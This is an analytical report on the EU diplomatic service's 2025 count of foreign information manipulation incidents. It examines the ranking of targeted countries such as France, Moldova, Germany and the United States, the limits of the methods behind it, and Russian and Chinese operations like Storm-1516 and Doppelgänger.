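# Foreign information manipulation against France, Moldova, Germany and the United States in 2025

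## What did the EEAS count, and which countries came out on top?

Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the European Union's term for organised, deceptive attempts by foreign actors to influence a country's public debate and politics. Typical examples are fake news websites, networks of fake social media accounts, forged documents, and videos in which politicians appear to say things they never said.

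The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has worked on information manipulation since 2015, when member states asked it to address Russian disinformation campaigns connected with the aggression against Ukraine, according to its *Information Integrity and Countering Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference (FIMI)* page. Its fourth report on FIMI threats, published in March 2026, covers 540 incidents detected during 2025 (EEAS, 2026). Ukraine was the most frequent target, followed by France, Moldova, Germany and the United States. The meaning of this ranking depends on what the EEAS counts as an incident, and so on how it defines FIMI.

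### FIMI and disinformation

The EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed the term FIMI because governments, platforms and civil society groups were using different words for the same problem. It defined FIMI as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. States or non-state groups can carry it out, including through proxies inside or outside their own territory. The 2026 report keeps this definition almost word for word.

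The count can include legal activity because the definition describes manipulation as "mostly non-illegal". Most of it breaks no law, although it can accompany a crime, as when it follows an illegal hack and leak of documents. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a non-profit organisation that studies disinformation, compares this with the rules of social media platforms, which also restrict much harmful but legal content. The definition requires only the potential for damage, so the EEAS counts an incident whether or not anybody believed it.

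Intent is harder to prove because outsiders rarely see the planning of an operation. The 2021 paper describes this as one of the main challenges and proposes inferring intent from behaviour. If an actor repeatedly combines the same deceptive methods, accident is an unlikely explanation. Analysts call these methods tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), terms also used in cyber-security. A tactic is an operational goal, a technique is an action that serves the goal, and a procedure is the particular combination of techniques that an actor tends to use.

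This focus on behaviour separates FIMI from disinformation. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project for exposing Russian disinformation, describes disinformation as false or misleading content that someone knowingly creates or shares, whether at home or abroad. FIMI concerns who is acting and how. A campaign manager who invents a scandal about a domestic rival spreads disinformation, but the EEAS would not count it because no foreign actor is involved. A foreign agency that pushes an accurate report of a violent crime through a thousand fake accounts is engaged in FIMI, so fact-checking alone is not enough to determine whether something belongs in the figures.

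### From a single post to an information manipulation set

The EEAS builds its data up from small pieces. Suppose, for example, that somebody sets up a website that looks like a regional newspaper and publishes an article accusing a minister of taking bribes from a hospital builder. With the article is a video in which an actor plays a whistleblower. Within an hour, 78 fake accounts on X repost the video.

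The EEAS calls each recorded piece of content an *observable*. The article, the video and the 78 posts make 80 observables. The website and the accounts that carry this content are *channels*, and there are 79 of them here.

Together, these make up one *incident*, which the EEAS defines as an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive. It describes each incident by its observables and its TTPs. In the bribery story, the tactic is to make an accusation look like local journalism, and the techniques include building the imitation newspaper and hiring the actor. The procedure is the order of events (newspaper, whistleblower, burst of reposts), which may be distinctive enough to recognise next time.

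Over the next two months, three more false stories appear about ministers from the same party, each released in much the same way. The four incidents now form a *campaign*, which is a coherent set of incidents over a period of time with a shared objective. Here, the objective is to discredit the governing party before an election.

Analysts then notice the same website template, the same server and dozens of the same accounts being used against the president of a neighbouring country. They group these assets and habits into an *information manipulation set* (IMS), the lasting digital footprint of what they presume to be one actor. The actor may remain unknown, and could be an intelligence service, a contracted public relations firm, or both. An IMS lets investigators follow the operation from one election to the next before they know who is behind it. Naming the actor responsible, called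 *attribution*, is a separate step that relies on technical evidence but is ultimately a political decision.

The vocabulary is still fairly new. In its June 2026 activity report, the EEAS (2026) says it agreed to use the IMS framework jointly with VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. EUvsDisinfo describes a wider effort, led by EU DisinfoLab, to get investigators and governments to use the same terms, because the lack of a shared framework had led to duplicated work.

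The most important unit in the 2025 figures is the incident, and every incident counts equally, however many people it reached. A forged letter that three people read and a video with three million views would each add one to the total.

### The totals for 2025

In 2025 the EEAS detected and analysed 540 incidents. They contained about 43,000 observables on 19 platforms and involved 10,500 channels, including fabricated news sites, blogs and social media accounts. The average incident had about 80 observables, as many as the invented one above. The EEAS presents the data as a selective sample and does not claim that they represent all such activity.

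X accounted for 88% of the recorded activity, or about 38,000 of the 43,000 observables. This is a share of observables, not of incidents, and it does not estimate how much of the world's manipulation happens on X. The EEAS attributes the concentration partly to the networks of fake accounts on X and the ease of opening new ones, and partly to X's data being easier to obtain than those of most other large platforms.

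The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents (about 157) to Russia and 6% (a little over 30) to China. It left the remaining 65% (roughly 350) unattributed. According to the EEAS, the unattributed incidents show signs of coordination with channels it has already linked to Russian or Chinese networks, but it has not firmly connected them to an operator or a source of money. The EEAS's *The threat landscape* page states that its work focuses in particular on Russia and China, so the split is a poor guide to what other states may have been doing.

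The channels give a similar picture. The EEAS mapped about 3,000 of the most active ones and sorted them by how close they stand to a state:

| Type of channel | Share of the mapped channels |
|---|---|
| Official state channels | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlets | 7% |
| State-linked channels | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channels | 86% |

The first two types operate openly. They include foreign ministries, embassies and broadcasters such as Russia's RT, so not all the FIMI the EEAS counts is covert. A state-aligned channel behaves like part of a state's network, but nobody has proved a link. Elsewhere in the same report, the EEAS puts the state-aligned share at 91%, apparently because it drew the line between the categories differently. On either figure, most of the channels behind the 540 incidents have no proven link to a state.

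### The fifteen most targeted countries

The EEAS names the 15 countries that incidents targeted most often. The shares in the right-hand column are each country's number divided by 540.

| Country | Incidents in 2025 | Share of all 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 112 | 20.7% |
| France | 107 | 19.8% |
| Moldova | 94 | 17.4% |
| Germany | 71 | 13.1% |
| United States | 51 | 9.4% |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 6.7% |
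| Armenia | 18 | 3.3% |
| Poland | 17 | 3.1% |
| Belgium | 16 | 3.0% |
| Syria | 15 | 2.8% |
| Romania | 14 | 2.6% |
| Japan | 13 | 2.4% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 13 | 2.4% |
| Spain | 11 | 2.0% |
| Italy | 11 | 2.0% |

A single incident must be able to count for several countries, so these shares add up to more than 100%. The 15 country counts total 599, which is 59 more than the number of incidents. The EEAS reports that more than 100 countries were targets in all, so even if each of the others appeared only once, the total would be at least 685.

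One forgery reproduced in the EEAS report shows why. It is a map, falsely credited to the French armed forces, of an alleged plan by Ukraine's allies to carve up the country as repayment for their aid. The map smears France and frightens Ukrainians, so an analyst could reasonably enter both countries as targets. The second row therefore means that France was a target, perhaps alongside others, in about one incident out of five.

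Only five incidents separate France from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, the state the EEAS holds responsible for most of the attributed cases. The sample is selective, so such a small gap means little. Every country below the United Kingdom has fewer than 20 incidents. The EEAS says EU states and their partners were targeted because of their support for Ukraine, major elections such as Germany's, and strains in the transatlantic relationship. It does not explain each country's position separately.

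### Events and people

Specific events triggered nearly half of the incidents. The EEAS sorts these events into elections and referendums, political occasions such as summits, security events (including attacks and natural disasters), court cases and arrests, and protests. According to the EEAS, emotionally charged moments give manipulators an audience that is already paying attention. The rest of the incidents had no such trigger, which suggests that manipulators also produce a steady output regardless of the news.

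Elections explain part of the country ranking. The EEAS found Russian activity against elections in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire during 2025, and all but the Czech Republic ranked in the top 15. But France and the United States ranked in the top five without holding a national election that year.

The report wrongly dates Moldova's parliamentary election to October 2025 in one passage, and in others it wrongly refers to a presidential election that year. The EEAS's June activity report gives the correct date for the parliamentary vote, 28 September 2025. That was less than a year after the presidential election and the referendum on joining the EU. The September date is the right one for comparing monthly incident volumes with the election calendar.

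Incidents also targeted nearly 140 individuals, most of them politicians. The EEAS names Presidents Maia Sandu of Moldova, Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine and Emmanuel Macron of France, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. It also names Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, who wrote the report's foreword. The EEAS interprets most personal attacks as attacks on what the person stands for.

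Operators also targeted around 200 organisations, with particular attention to political institutions and the security sector (armed forces, intelligence agencies, police). The EEAS sees this as an effort to weaken public confidence in a country's ability to defend itself. Operators both attacked and impersonated news media.

### How many incidents involved AI

The EEAS found AI-related TTPs in 147 of the 540 incidents (27%). These techniques use AI to make or spread content, for instance through machine-written articles, cloned voices, synthetic images and automated translation.

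The EEAS reports that incidents involving AI rose by 259%, from 41 a year earlier to 147. A larger sample explains very little of this increase. The total number of incidents grew by only 7% from 505, while the share involving AI rose from about 8% to 27%.

The two yearly figures show a steep rise in the use of AI, but they cannot establish that it has increased "exponentially", as Kallas writes in the foreword. The 27% is a share of incidents, not of content, and the EEAS does not report what proportion of the 43,000 observables came from an AI tool.

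Some later accounts confuse the 147 incidents with recorded AI use with the total of 540. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, in *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026), reported 540 incidents "involving artificial intelligence", three times the 180 of the year before. But 540 is the EEAS's total for incidents of every kind, and the figure of 180 appears nowhere in its count. The analysts recorded no AI technique in 393 of the 2025 incidents, nearly three quarters of the sample.

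## Does the ranking show who is attacked most?

The ranking shows which countries came up most often in the Russian and Chinese activity that the EEAS was watching in 2025. It is much weaker evidence of which countries were attacked most. The EEAS calls the data a "selective, time-bound sample", yet in the same report it says attacks are becoming more frequent. The sample grew by only 35 incidents from the previous report, and analysts could have found that many more by searching more.

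### What the EEAS watches

Analysts find an operation more easily when it reuses accounts, servers or methods they already know. A new actor with no ties to a known network may never appear in the data. Even the unattributed incidents in the sample have ties to Russian or Chinese networks, so a country targeted mainly by another government would hardly appear in the ranking.

The EEAS also acknowledges that it does not cover all regions or languages. Its June 2026 activity report describes monitoring by task forces for Eastern Europe, the Western Balkans, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. For Asia and Latin America, it mostly lists training courses, conferences and publicity campaigns, so a low count there is weak evidence of how much manipulation takes place.

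Coverage also changed during the year. The EEAS extended its African monitoring to sixteen countries and regions and began monitoring for Armenia's 2026 election. It worked with Poland, Romania and the Netherlands to monitor the Moldovan election, with help from G7 partners and the Moldovan authorities. Moldova came third in the ranking and Armenia seventh. Elections attract both manipulators and analysts, and the count does not distinguish more attacks from closer monitoring. Moldova may well have been the third most attacked country, but a country attacked just as much with fewer people watching would have ranked lower.

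The choice of platform also affects the ranking, since 88% of the recorded content comes from X. The EEAS notes that TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts active during the Moldovan election, which is more than the 10,500 channels in the EEAS's worldwide sample for 2025. In the Czech Republic, hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts spread pro-Kremlin messages before the parliamentary election, but the country is missing from the ranking's top 15.

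The reliance on X probably moves some countries up the ranking. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation that mass-produces fake videos, posts its Western European-language material on X and its Eastern European-language material on Telegram. Analysts who can see more of X than of Telegram will therefore find more of its French and German material. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much this raised France and Germany in the ranking.

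The sample is also tiny compared with the total output. Portal Kombat, a Russia-aligned network of automated news sites, published around 10,000 articles a day in 2025, so in five days it produced more than the 43,000 pieces of content that the EEAS recorded from all sources in a year.

### What counts as an attack on a country

A country can be the subject of an attack without being its audience. The EEAS found that false stories about the leaders of Moldova and Armenia often circulated in Western European languages rather than in Romanian, Armenian or Russian, and concluded that the operators wanted to reach people well beyond those countries' voters. For example, a fabricated scandal about Maia Sandu written in French attacks Moldova's president but is meant to mislead readers in France. The ranking has a single column for both kinds of target, so it cannot show whose citizens saw the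 most manipulation.

The shares cannot be added together because one incident can count for several countries. France has 107 incidents and Germany 71. If no incident targeted both, the two countries together account for 178 incidents, or 33% of the total. If every incident against Germany also targeted France, they account for 107, or 20%. The published totals do not show where in that range the true figure lies. For France, Moldova, Germany and the United States together, the range is 107 to 323 incidents.

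Analysts also have to judge how much activity counts as one incident. Operation Overload made more than 700 videos in 2025, and nearly half of its impersonation videos targeted Moldova or Armenia. If most of the 700 were impersonations, around 300 targeted these two countries, which together have 112 recorded incidents from all operations combined. So analysts must have grouped many videos into one incident or left them out. Grouping makes sense when the videos belong to one campaign, but ranking countries by number of videos could put them in a different order.

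### The comparison with earlier years

The EEAS's third report covered 505 incidents between 4 November 2023 and 4 November 2024. Its second report (EEAS, 2024) covered 750 in the year before. The three samples differ so much that changes in method must explain part of the difference.

| | Second report | Third report | Fourth report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Dec 2022 to Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 to Nov 2024 | Jan to Dec 2025 |
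| Incidents | 750 | 505 | 540 |
| Channels | about 4,000 | 38,000 | 10,500 |
| Channels per incident | 5 | 75 | 19 |
| Incidents targeting Ukraine | 160 (21%) | almost half | 112 (21%) |
| Incidents involving AI | fewer than 20 (under 3%) | 41 (8%) | 147 (27%) |

The number of channels fell by 72% between the last two reports while the number of incidents rose. The drop more likely reflects how far analysts traced the reposts than an equally large decline in the networks themselves. The EEAS reports that several networks grew in 2025, and that the sources behind Storm-1516, a Russian operation that plants fabricated scandals, almost doubled their output. One incident boosted by a large network of disposable accounts can add anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of channels, depending on how many of the accounts analysts record.

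Ukraine's figures are also hard to interpret. Its count fell by more than half in 2025, from roughly 250 incidents (almost half of 505). But the EEAS says that Russia mobilised every layer of its apparatus against Ukraine throughout the year. A change in coding could produce the same drop. Much of the material that smears France or Germany does so over their support for Ukraine, and a stricter rule on when such incidents also count against Ukraine would lower its total even if Russia's behaviour stayed the same.

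The choice of denominator can matter just as much. In the second report, analysts recorded a country as the target in only 49% of the 750 incidents. Ukraine's 160 incidents are 21% of the total, but about 44% of those in which a country was recorded as the target. Comparing percentages across the reports requires knowing which base each one uses.

Some of the movement surely reflects a real change in targeting. Moldova held a parliamentary election in September 2025, and the EEAS says that Russian operations shifted from focusing on the EU and the United States in parallel to focusing more on Europe. The longer comparison fits this. Between 2023 and 2025, recorded incidents rose from 25 to 107 for France and from 31 to 71 for Germany, while they fell from 58 to 51 for the United States. However, the second report warns that its evidence "should not be used to draw conclusions about general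 trends in FIMI". The fourfold rise for France is a difference between two samples, and it is unknown how much incidents rose outside them.

The third report's sample ends on 4 November 2024 and the fourth's begins on 1 January 2025, so there is also an eight-week gap between them. Neither sample therefore includes one of the best-known cases of recent years, Romania's presidential election, whose first round the constitutional court annulled after reports of Russian interference.

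### What this does to the rise in AI use

The growth from 41 AI-related incidents to 147 comes from the same shifting samples, but it is more reliable than the country figures. The share would be unchanged only if AI had also featured in 27% of the incidents in the third report, or about 137 instead of 41. Analysts would have to have missed it in 96 of the 464 incidents where they recorded none, or about one in five. They may have missed some, since machine-written text often leaves no trace. They recognised it in one network linked to Chinese state media partly because operators had left error messages and prompts on the websites. But an oversight on that scale seems unlikely, and the share had already been rising, from under 3% in the second report.

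The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Operation Overload and Storm-1516 both use cloned voices and were more active in 2025. When operations that rely on AI make up more of the sample, the AI share rises even if no other operator changes its habits. But missed cases would make the 27% figure too low. The safest conclusion is that AI became common in the operations the EEAS follows most closely. Applying the 259% growth rate to foreign manipulation in general would require a representative sample.

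### Which foreign actors count

In January 2025, weeks before the German election, Elon Musk used X, which he owned, to support the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), and hosted a livestream with its leader, Alice Weidel. He was about to take a role in the incoming Trump administration. Members of the European Parliament accused him of artificially making his own posts more visible (Fortune, 2025) and asked the European Commission to investigate. Critics of the EEAS see a double standard. They argue that the same actions by a Russian oligarch would be in the database.

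The EEAS's definition gives a partial answer, because an incident requires an intent to deceive. Someone who endorses a party under their own name deceives nobody about who is speaking, but secretly changing a platform's ranking system to favour that endorsement could involve such an intent. The Commission made a similar distinction under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission enforces and the EEAS does not. According to Eunews (2025), its spokesmen told reporters that Musk was free to express his views and hold the livestream, but that they would look at how far X boosted it.

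Acting openly does not by itself exclude Musk's endorsement from the EEAS's definition, though, because the EEAS also tracks Russian embassies and the broadcaster RT, which do not hide who they are. His being a private citizen does not exclude it either, since the definition covers non-state actors and proxies. Asma Mhalla, a researcher in digital policy, told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that Musk had committed no crime, but asked whether he was acting as a proxy for the new US administration. Proof of hidden boosting would bring the case much closer to the definition. Without it, the endorsement was open foreign influence, which the definition excludes whichever country it comes from.

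The EEAS's mandate explains the rest. Kallas (2026) said in *Keynote speech by HRVP Kaja Kallas at the 2026 Conference* that the service looks mainly at Russia and China "because these are our own challenges", and that others could apply the same approach to any country. She also complained that people who openly support particular political groups in Europe influence platforms, but treated this as a problem for platform regulation.

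Proto, Lamoso-González and Bouza García (2025) argue in *The EU's FIMI Turn* that the EEAS adopted the FIMI concept partly to make disinformation more manageable and partly to fit it to the powers the EEAS already had. On this view, the definition cannot independently justify the mandate, because the mandate helped to shape it. That seems right to me as a criticism of any claim that the definition is neutral, but it does not cast doubt on the recorded incidents.

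Compossible's *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report* (2026) makes the broadest version of the objection. An advocacy blog prepared the report partly with AI tools and published it in response to the EEAS. The report argues that the EEAS leaves out operations by the United States, Israel and technology billionaires for political reasons, and that American and Israeli actors are behind a significant part of the 65% of incidents without attribution. The EEAS, however, links those unattributed incidents to Russian or Chinese networks.

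Several of the blog's examples also fit the definition poorly. In May 2025 Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, told a conference in Poland to elect the candidate whom the Trump administration preferred, and linked the result to the American military presence. Poles had good reason to object to this pressure from a foreign government on their election, but it was not disguised. The blog is more convincing when it argues that a method meant for any actor has mostly been applied to two. If the EEAS searched for covert American or Israeli operations as hard as it searches for Russian ones, the country totals could change by an unknown amount.

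### The charge of censorship

The US government has the opposite objection, that European institutions already police too much speech. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance accused European governments of using the word "disinformation" to suppress opinions they disliked. By December 2025 the State Department had stopped most of its own work on foreign manipulation. That month it barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

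Most of this criticism concerns the Digital Services Act and the moderation of posts, whereas counting an incident does not remove anything from the internet. But the EEAS does more than count, and most of the behaviour it records is legal, so it is fair to worry about where its findings lead. Sanctions are the hardest case. The EEAS maintains that they target the people and structures behind an operation and do not regulate content. Kallas, however, said the sanctions list included people and businesses "spreading propaganda and conspiracy theories", which describes the content of their speech. The EU could answer Washington better if it always named the deceptive conduct for which it had sanctioned someone.

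### How far to trust the order

Storm-1516's fake websites offer a partial check on the ranking. The operation created 453 of them in 2025, in five networks. According to the EEAS, four of the networks were for German, American, French and Moldovan audiences, and the fifth was for general use. Those are the four countries that follow Ukraine in the ranking. This evidence comes from the same institution as the ranking and covers only one operation, but the operators' choice of audiences does not depend on how analysts divide content into incidents.

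The ranking is evidence of which countries belong in the top group, but not of their order within it. Modest changes in coding would probably not close the gap between the United Kingdom, with 36 incidents, and Armenia, with 18. The 13-incident gap between France and Moldova is less certain. To test it, another organisation would have to count incidents using the same unit but covering other languages and platforms.

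## Who runs the operations, and how do they work?

Behind many of the incidents of 2025 are long-running operations, six of which matter most for France, Moldova, Germany and the United States. Five promote Russian interests and one promotes Chinese interests. The EEAS describes them as follows:

| Operation | What it makes | Output in 2025 | Who runs it, according to the EEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
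| Storm-1516 | Staged scandals on fake news sites | 453 websites | Not attributed, Russia-aligned |
| Operation Overload | Short videos impersonating media and institutions | More than 700 videos | Not attributed, Russia-aligned |
| Doppelgänger | Copies of real news sites | Fewer cloned sites than before | Social Design Agency and Struktura |
| RRN | Invented news brands | About 15 articles a week | Social Design Agency |
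| Portal Kombat | Automated news sites | About 10,000 articles a day | Russia-aligned |
| Spamouflage | Posts from clusters of fake accounts | No total published | China-aligned |

The last column is more cautious than some governments' public statements. It also helps explain why the EEAS left 65% of incidents unattributed. If the EEAS used the same labels in its incident count, those unattributed incidents include much of the work of Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, even though investigators know a good deal about at least one of them.

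### How Storm-1516 builds a story

The most detailed account of Storm-1516 is an analysis by the French agency VIGINUM of 77 operations carried out between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. VIGINUM's parent body, the SGDSN, which coordinates French security policy, published it in May 2025. Each operation consists of one false story and everything done to spread it. Thirty-five of the stories attacked Ukraine, and 14 of those claimed that President Zelensky and his circle had spent Western aid on yachts, villas, a casino or a car once owned by Hitler. The other 42 attacked Western politicians, elections or exiled Russian dissidents.

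VIGINUM believes that in more than half of the operations, the operators recruited amateurs to play a whistleblower, read a voice-over or act out a scene. They chose performers to suit the story, such as an Arabic speaker for one about Islamic State fighters in Ukraine and a Spanish speaker for one about cocaine from Argentina. Fact-checkers identified a supposed employee of Cartier in New York as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The results vary in quality. Many of the French and English speakers have strong Eastern European accents, and one forged article from *The Independent* was dated after the operators first posted it. Since early 2024, the operators have also used AI-generated faces and voices.

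The operators then publish the video somewhere that does not look Russian. In 45 of the 77 operations, they used disposable accounts on platforms such as YouTube, X and TikTok. They probably bought some of these in bulk, since three YouTube accounts that released unrelated stories in September 2023 had all been created on the same day a year earlier. They gave other accounts a short biography. "Jules Vincent", a supposed freelance journalist, began posting about ecology on X on 15 November 2023. Twelve days later, the account released a video claiming that Zelensky and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. It kept posting about the environment until early December, and then the operators gradually abandoned it.

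In at least 18 cases the story first appeared on CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, or on its social media accounts. In others the operators used somebody else's account or website and probably paid the owners. The owner of one American-themed X account admitted taking $100 to post a video about illegal voting. The payment came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist who has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since 2022.

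The next step is what VIGINUM calls laundering, which it found in at least half of the operations. The operators write an article about the video and get a news site, usually in Africa or the Middle East, to publish it. Anyone who repeats the story can then cite the foreign press. A false story about a sexual scandal involving Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, went through these steps in three days. A disposable YouTube account posted the video on 29 July 2024, a Nigerian news site ran the article on 30 July, and the wider network began citing that site on 31 July. At least seven laundered articles carried a label such as "sponsored". *The South African*, an online newspaper, acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for one of them.

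Finally, the operators spread the story to its intended audience. CopyCop sites publish their own versions, sometimes on more than a hundred domains at once. Pro-Russian commentators and paid influencers post it in several languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also found at least 194 fake users promoting the stories in the comment sections of outlets including the *Daily Mail* and Fox News. A few days later, a regular group of Telegram channels shares the story with Russian readers, so it also serves as domestic propaganda.

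After that, people outside the operation do much of the spreading, so its operators need to pay only for the first few steps. Russian embassies and state broadcasters have repeated the stories, and so have American members of Congress. VIGINUM considers most of this repetition opportunistic or unwitting, which makes the operation hard to measure.

In 2025, according to the EEAS, Storm-1516 relied less on Telegram channels and more on a network of contracted influencers, and it produced more material offline, including footage of polling stations for the Moldovan election.

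### Who is behind Storm-1516

The firmest evidence concerns John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the CopyCop sites and thinks he may also help to make the content. On one day in May 2024 he registered at least 84 domains. VIGINUM links the sites through shared servers and similarities in their registration and setup. For example, one fake French news site used the same server address as a site promoting Dougan's technology business.

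The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2024) reported that Dougan had acknowledged owning a group of new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. The purpose and funding of those sites are disputed.

Two other possible links to the Russian state are the Centre for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and Yury Khoroshenky. The ultranationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin founded the centre, and Valery Korovin directs it. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned both the centre and Korovin, accusing them of directing and subsidising deepfakes about American presidential candidates. The Treasury also said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had supported the centre's work, but did not name Khoroshenky. According to documents that a European intelligence service gave to the *Washington Post*, Khoroshenky is an officer in the GRU's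 Unit 29155 and financed and coordinated Storm-1516. The documents record payments to Dougan from April 2022.

VIGINUM found close ties but could not confirm that either the think tank or Khoroshenky played a direct part. A conference programme from October 2022 lists Dougan, Korovin and a man whose surname is very similar to Khoroshenky's, whom it describes as the think tank's deputy director. Leaked data list an address matching GRU headquarters for a Yury Khoroshenky with the same patronymic. Dougan has also recorded videos in the office that the think tank gives as its address.

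Separate evidence points to Project Lakhta, also known as the Internet Research Agency, the influence organisation founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. Microsoft suggested in 2024 that Storm-1516 was an offshoot of it. In May that year, Recorded Future reported no evidence of such a link except that CopyCop had promoted a foundation Prigozhin once financed. VIGINUM later found two cases that it concluded could not have happened without coordination. In one, in October 2023, Storm-1516 released a video of an Algerian who claimed to have joined Ukraine's Azov battalion. The video seems to have served to publicise a fake Azov recruitment site, which VIGINUM attributes to Lakhta and which had been online for only ten days. Lakhta had also previously used at least 17 of the news sites that laundered stories for Storm-1516.

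This is good evidence that the two groups cooperated and shared contacts, but it does not show who gave the orders. Public claims about who did rely heavily on the intelligence documents and the Treasury's statement, and outsiders cannot tell how independent these are of each other. Dougan's role is much easier to check because several research teams have examined web registrations and server records.

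Governments have been more willing than their analysts to blame Russia. On the day VIGINUM published its findings, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) said Russia had created Storm-1516 for its information war. VIGINUM wrote only that a Russian intelligence service was potentially coordinating it. Germany publicly blamed Russia in December 2025. The EEAS still called the operation "non-attributed" in March 2026, although the EU had by then sanctioned Dougan for information manipulation. The two positions are compatible, since sanctioning one man does not establish which state body directs him, but "non-attributed" gives readers a poor idea of how much investigators know.

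### Are CopyCop and Storm-1516 the same operation?

The EEAS and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) both treat CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one operation. Recorded Future considers it very likely that Dougan runs the sites with support from Korovin's think tank and the GRU. VIGINUM instead regards CopyCop as Dougan's network of websites, which is now an integral part of Storm-1516 but also has other users. Prigozhin's former foundation publishes some of its "investigations" there, as do media linked to Russian intelligence services.

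VIGINUM's version fits the evidence better. Some of the sites date from 2017, six years before the first known Storm-1516 story, and a network with several users is closer to a publishing service than to a campaign. This affects attribution, because an article on a CopyCop site points to Dougan's infrastructure but may come from a different Russian group.

VIGINUM had linked at least 293 sites to CopyCop by late March 2025, counting from 2017. By September, Recorded Future had counted more than 300 for 2025 alone, including 141 posing as French media, 94 aimed at Germany and 35 aimed at the United States. The EEAS counted 453 for the year. These figures cover different periods, so they do not contradict one another, but the "2025" label is imprecise. In an earlier report on the German election, Recorded Future (2025) dated the first of the 94 German sites to November 2024. VIGINUM likewise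 found that the operators registered more than a hundred domains for the German campaign between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025. Unless the EEAS is counting a different set of German sites, some of its 453 were online before 2025.

The operators also make little use of most sites. They register them in batches, fill them with news articles rewritten by an AI model, and then leave many unused until they have a story of their own to publish. Of the 35 American sites, all registered on 29 January 2025, only six had carried one of the operation's own stories or been mentioned on social media by September. The number of sites is therefore a better guide to which audiences the operators were preparing to reach than to how much disinformation those audiences received.

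This kind of confusion is common, and EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) warns that it makes the activity look larger than it is. For example, a report on "CopyCop" and another on "Storm-1516" can look like evidence of two threats when both describe the same websites.

### Operation Overload

Operation Overload's operators make short videos that appear to come from real news organisations or public institutions. One set of fake accounts, which the EEAS calls seeders, posts each video on X or Bluesky. A second set, the amplifiers, then reshares the seeders' posts so that a video from an unknown account appears popular. Some posts also direct readers to fake articles.

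The operators distributed more than 700 videos over the year, an average of about two a day, but output rose sharply around major events and peaked at 20 in one day. They began distributing videos months before the Moldovan election. For smaller or unexpected events, they typically started a few days before or within 48 hours after. They reused a few themes, including hostility to Ukraine, rigged elections, security scares and unfit leaders, and adapted them to each country.

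The operation also floods newsrooms with fake content, which is where its name comes from. In 2024 CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, described how pro-Russian actors were doing this to divert newsrooms' efforts. A journalist takes longer to check a fake than an operator takes to make the next one, so a video can waste a newsroom's time even if no member of the public ever sees it.

The EEAS does not name Overload's operator. It calls Overload Russia-aligned because of what the videos promote and when they appear. Overload and Storm-1516 both concentrated on Moldova as its September election approached, and both turned mainly to Armenia afterwards. A common client could explain this timing, but so could two separate teams following the same Russian foreign policy priorities. The EEAS cites nothing comparable to the server records behind the case against Dougan.

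### Doppelgänger and RRN

Doppelgänger's operators have impersonated news outlets including *Der Spiegel*, *Die Welt* and *Le Point* to exploit their reputations. They register web addresses that closely resemble the real ones, copy the outlets' designs and publish their own articles under the outlets' names. Fake accounts on X then circulate the articles. In earlier years, this increased recorded views without producing real engagement.

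The operation held steady or declined slightly in 2025. It began targeting Hebrew speakers and added new copies of Ukrainian news sites, but it registered fewer imitation web addresses overall and appears to have stopped using its usual method on Meta's platforms. Unlike Overload, it did not increase production after major events.

RRN invents news brands instead of copying them. It is the best-known outlet in a group the EEAS calls Media Brands. The group runs about five websites for audiences in Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Turkey, the United States and the Middle East and North Africa. The sites publish articles and videos of supposed expert interviews. AI tools generated many of the articles, and people affiliated with MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, wrote others. In December 2025 RRN changed its name for the second time, to the "Researchers and Reporters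 Network".

Attribution is firmest for Doppelgänger and RRN. The EEAS says without qualification that Social Design Agency and Struktura operate Doppelgänger, and that Social Design Agency also runs RRN. The EU has sanctioned both companies. Every member state must agree to such sanctions, and the decision draws partly on intelligence, so the public cannot inspect all the evidence. Even so, naming two companies is a much stronger claim than calling an operation "Russia-aligned". In March 2024 Storm-1516 tried to shift the blame with a story that the US State Department ran Doppelgänger with help from exiled Russian dissidents.

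Researchers also divide these operations differently. VIGINUM's 2025 report treats "RRN/Doppelgänger" as one operation, and Recorded Future counted seven invented news brands aimed at Germany as part of Doppelgänger. A working group that included VIGINUM, the EEAS and the German Foreign Office has since separated RRN from Doppelgänger. According to CheckFirst's *A collective approach to documenting the supply chain of disinformation*, the group now distinguishes Doppelgänger, RRN, Storm-1516, Overload and a fifth operation, Undercut. The same company is behind both Doppelgänger and RRN, so the split between them is based on methods and websites.

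### Portal Kombat

Portal Kombat mostly republishes pro-Russian material produced by others. It presents itself as a news aggregator and posts the material automatically, in many languages, on 101 websites. The network publishes 10,000 articles a day, or about 100 per site. RRN would need almost 13 years to publish that many, so article counts are a poor way to compare the two.

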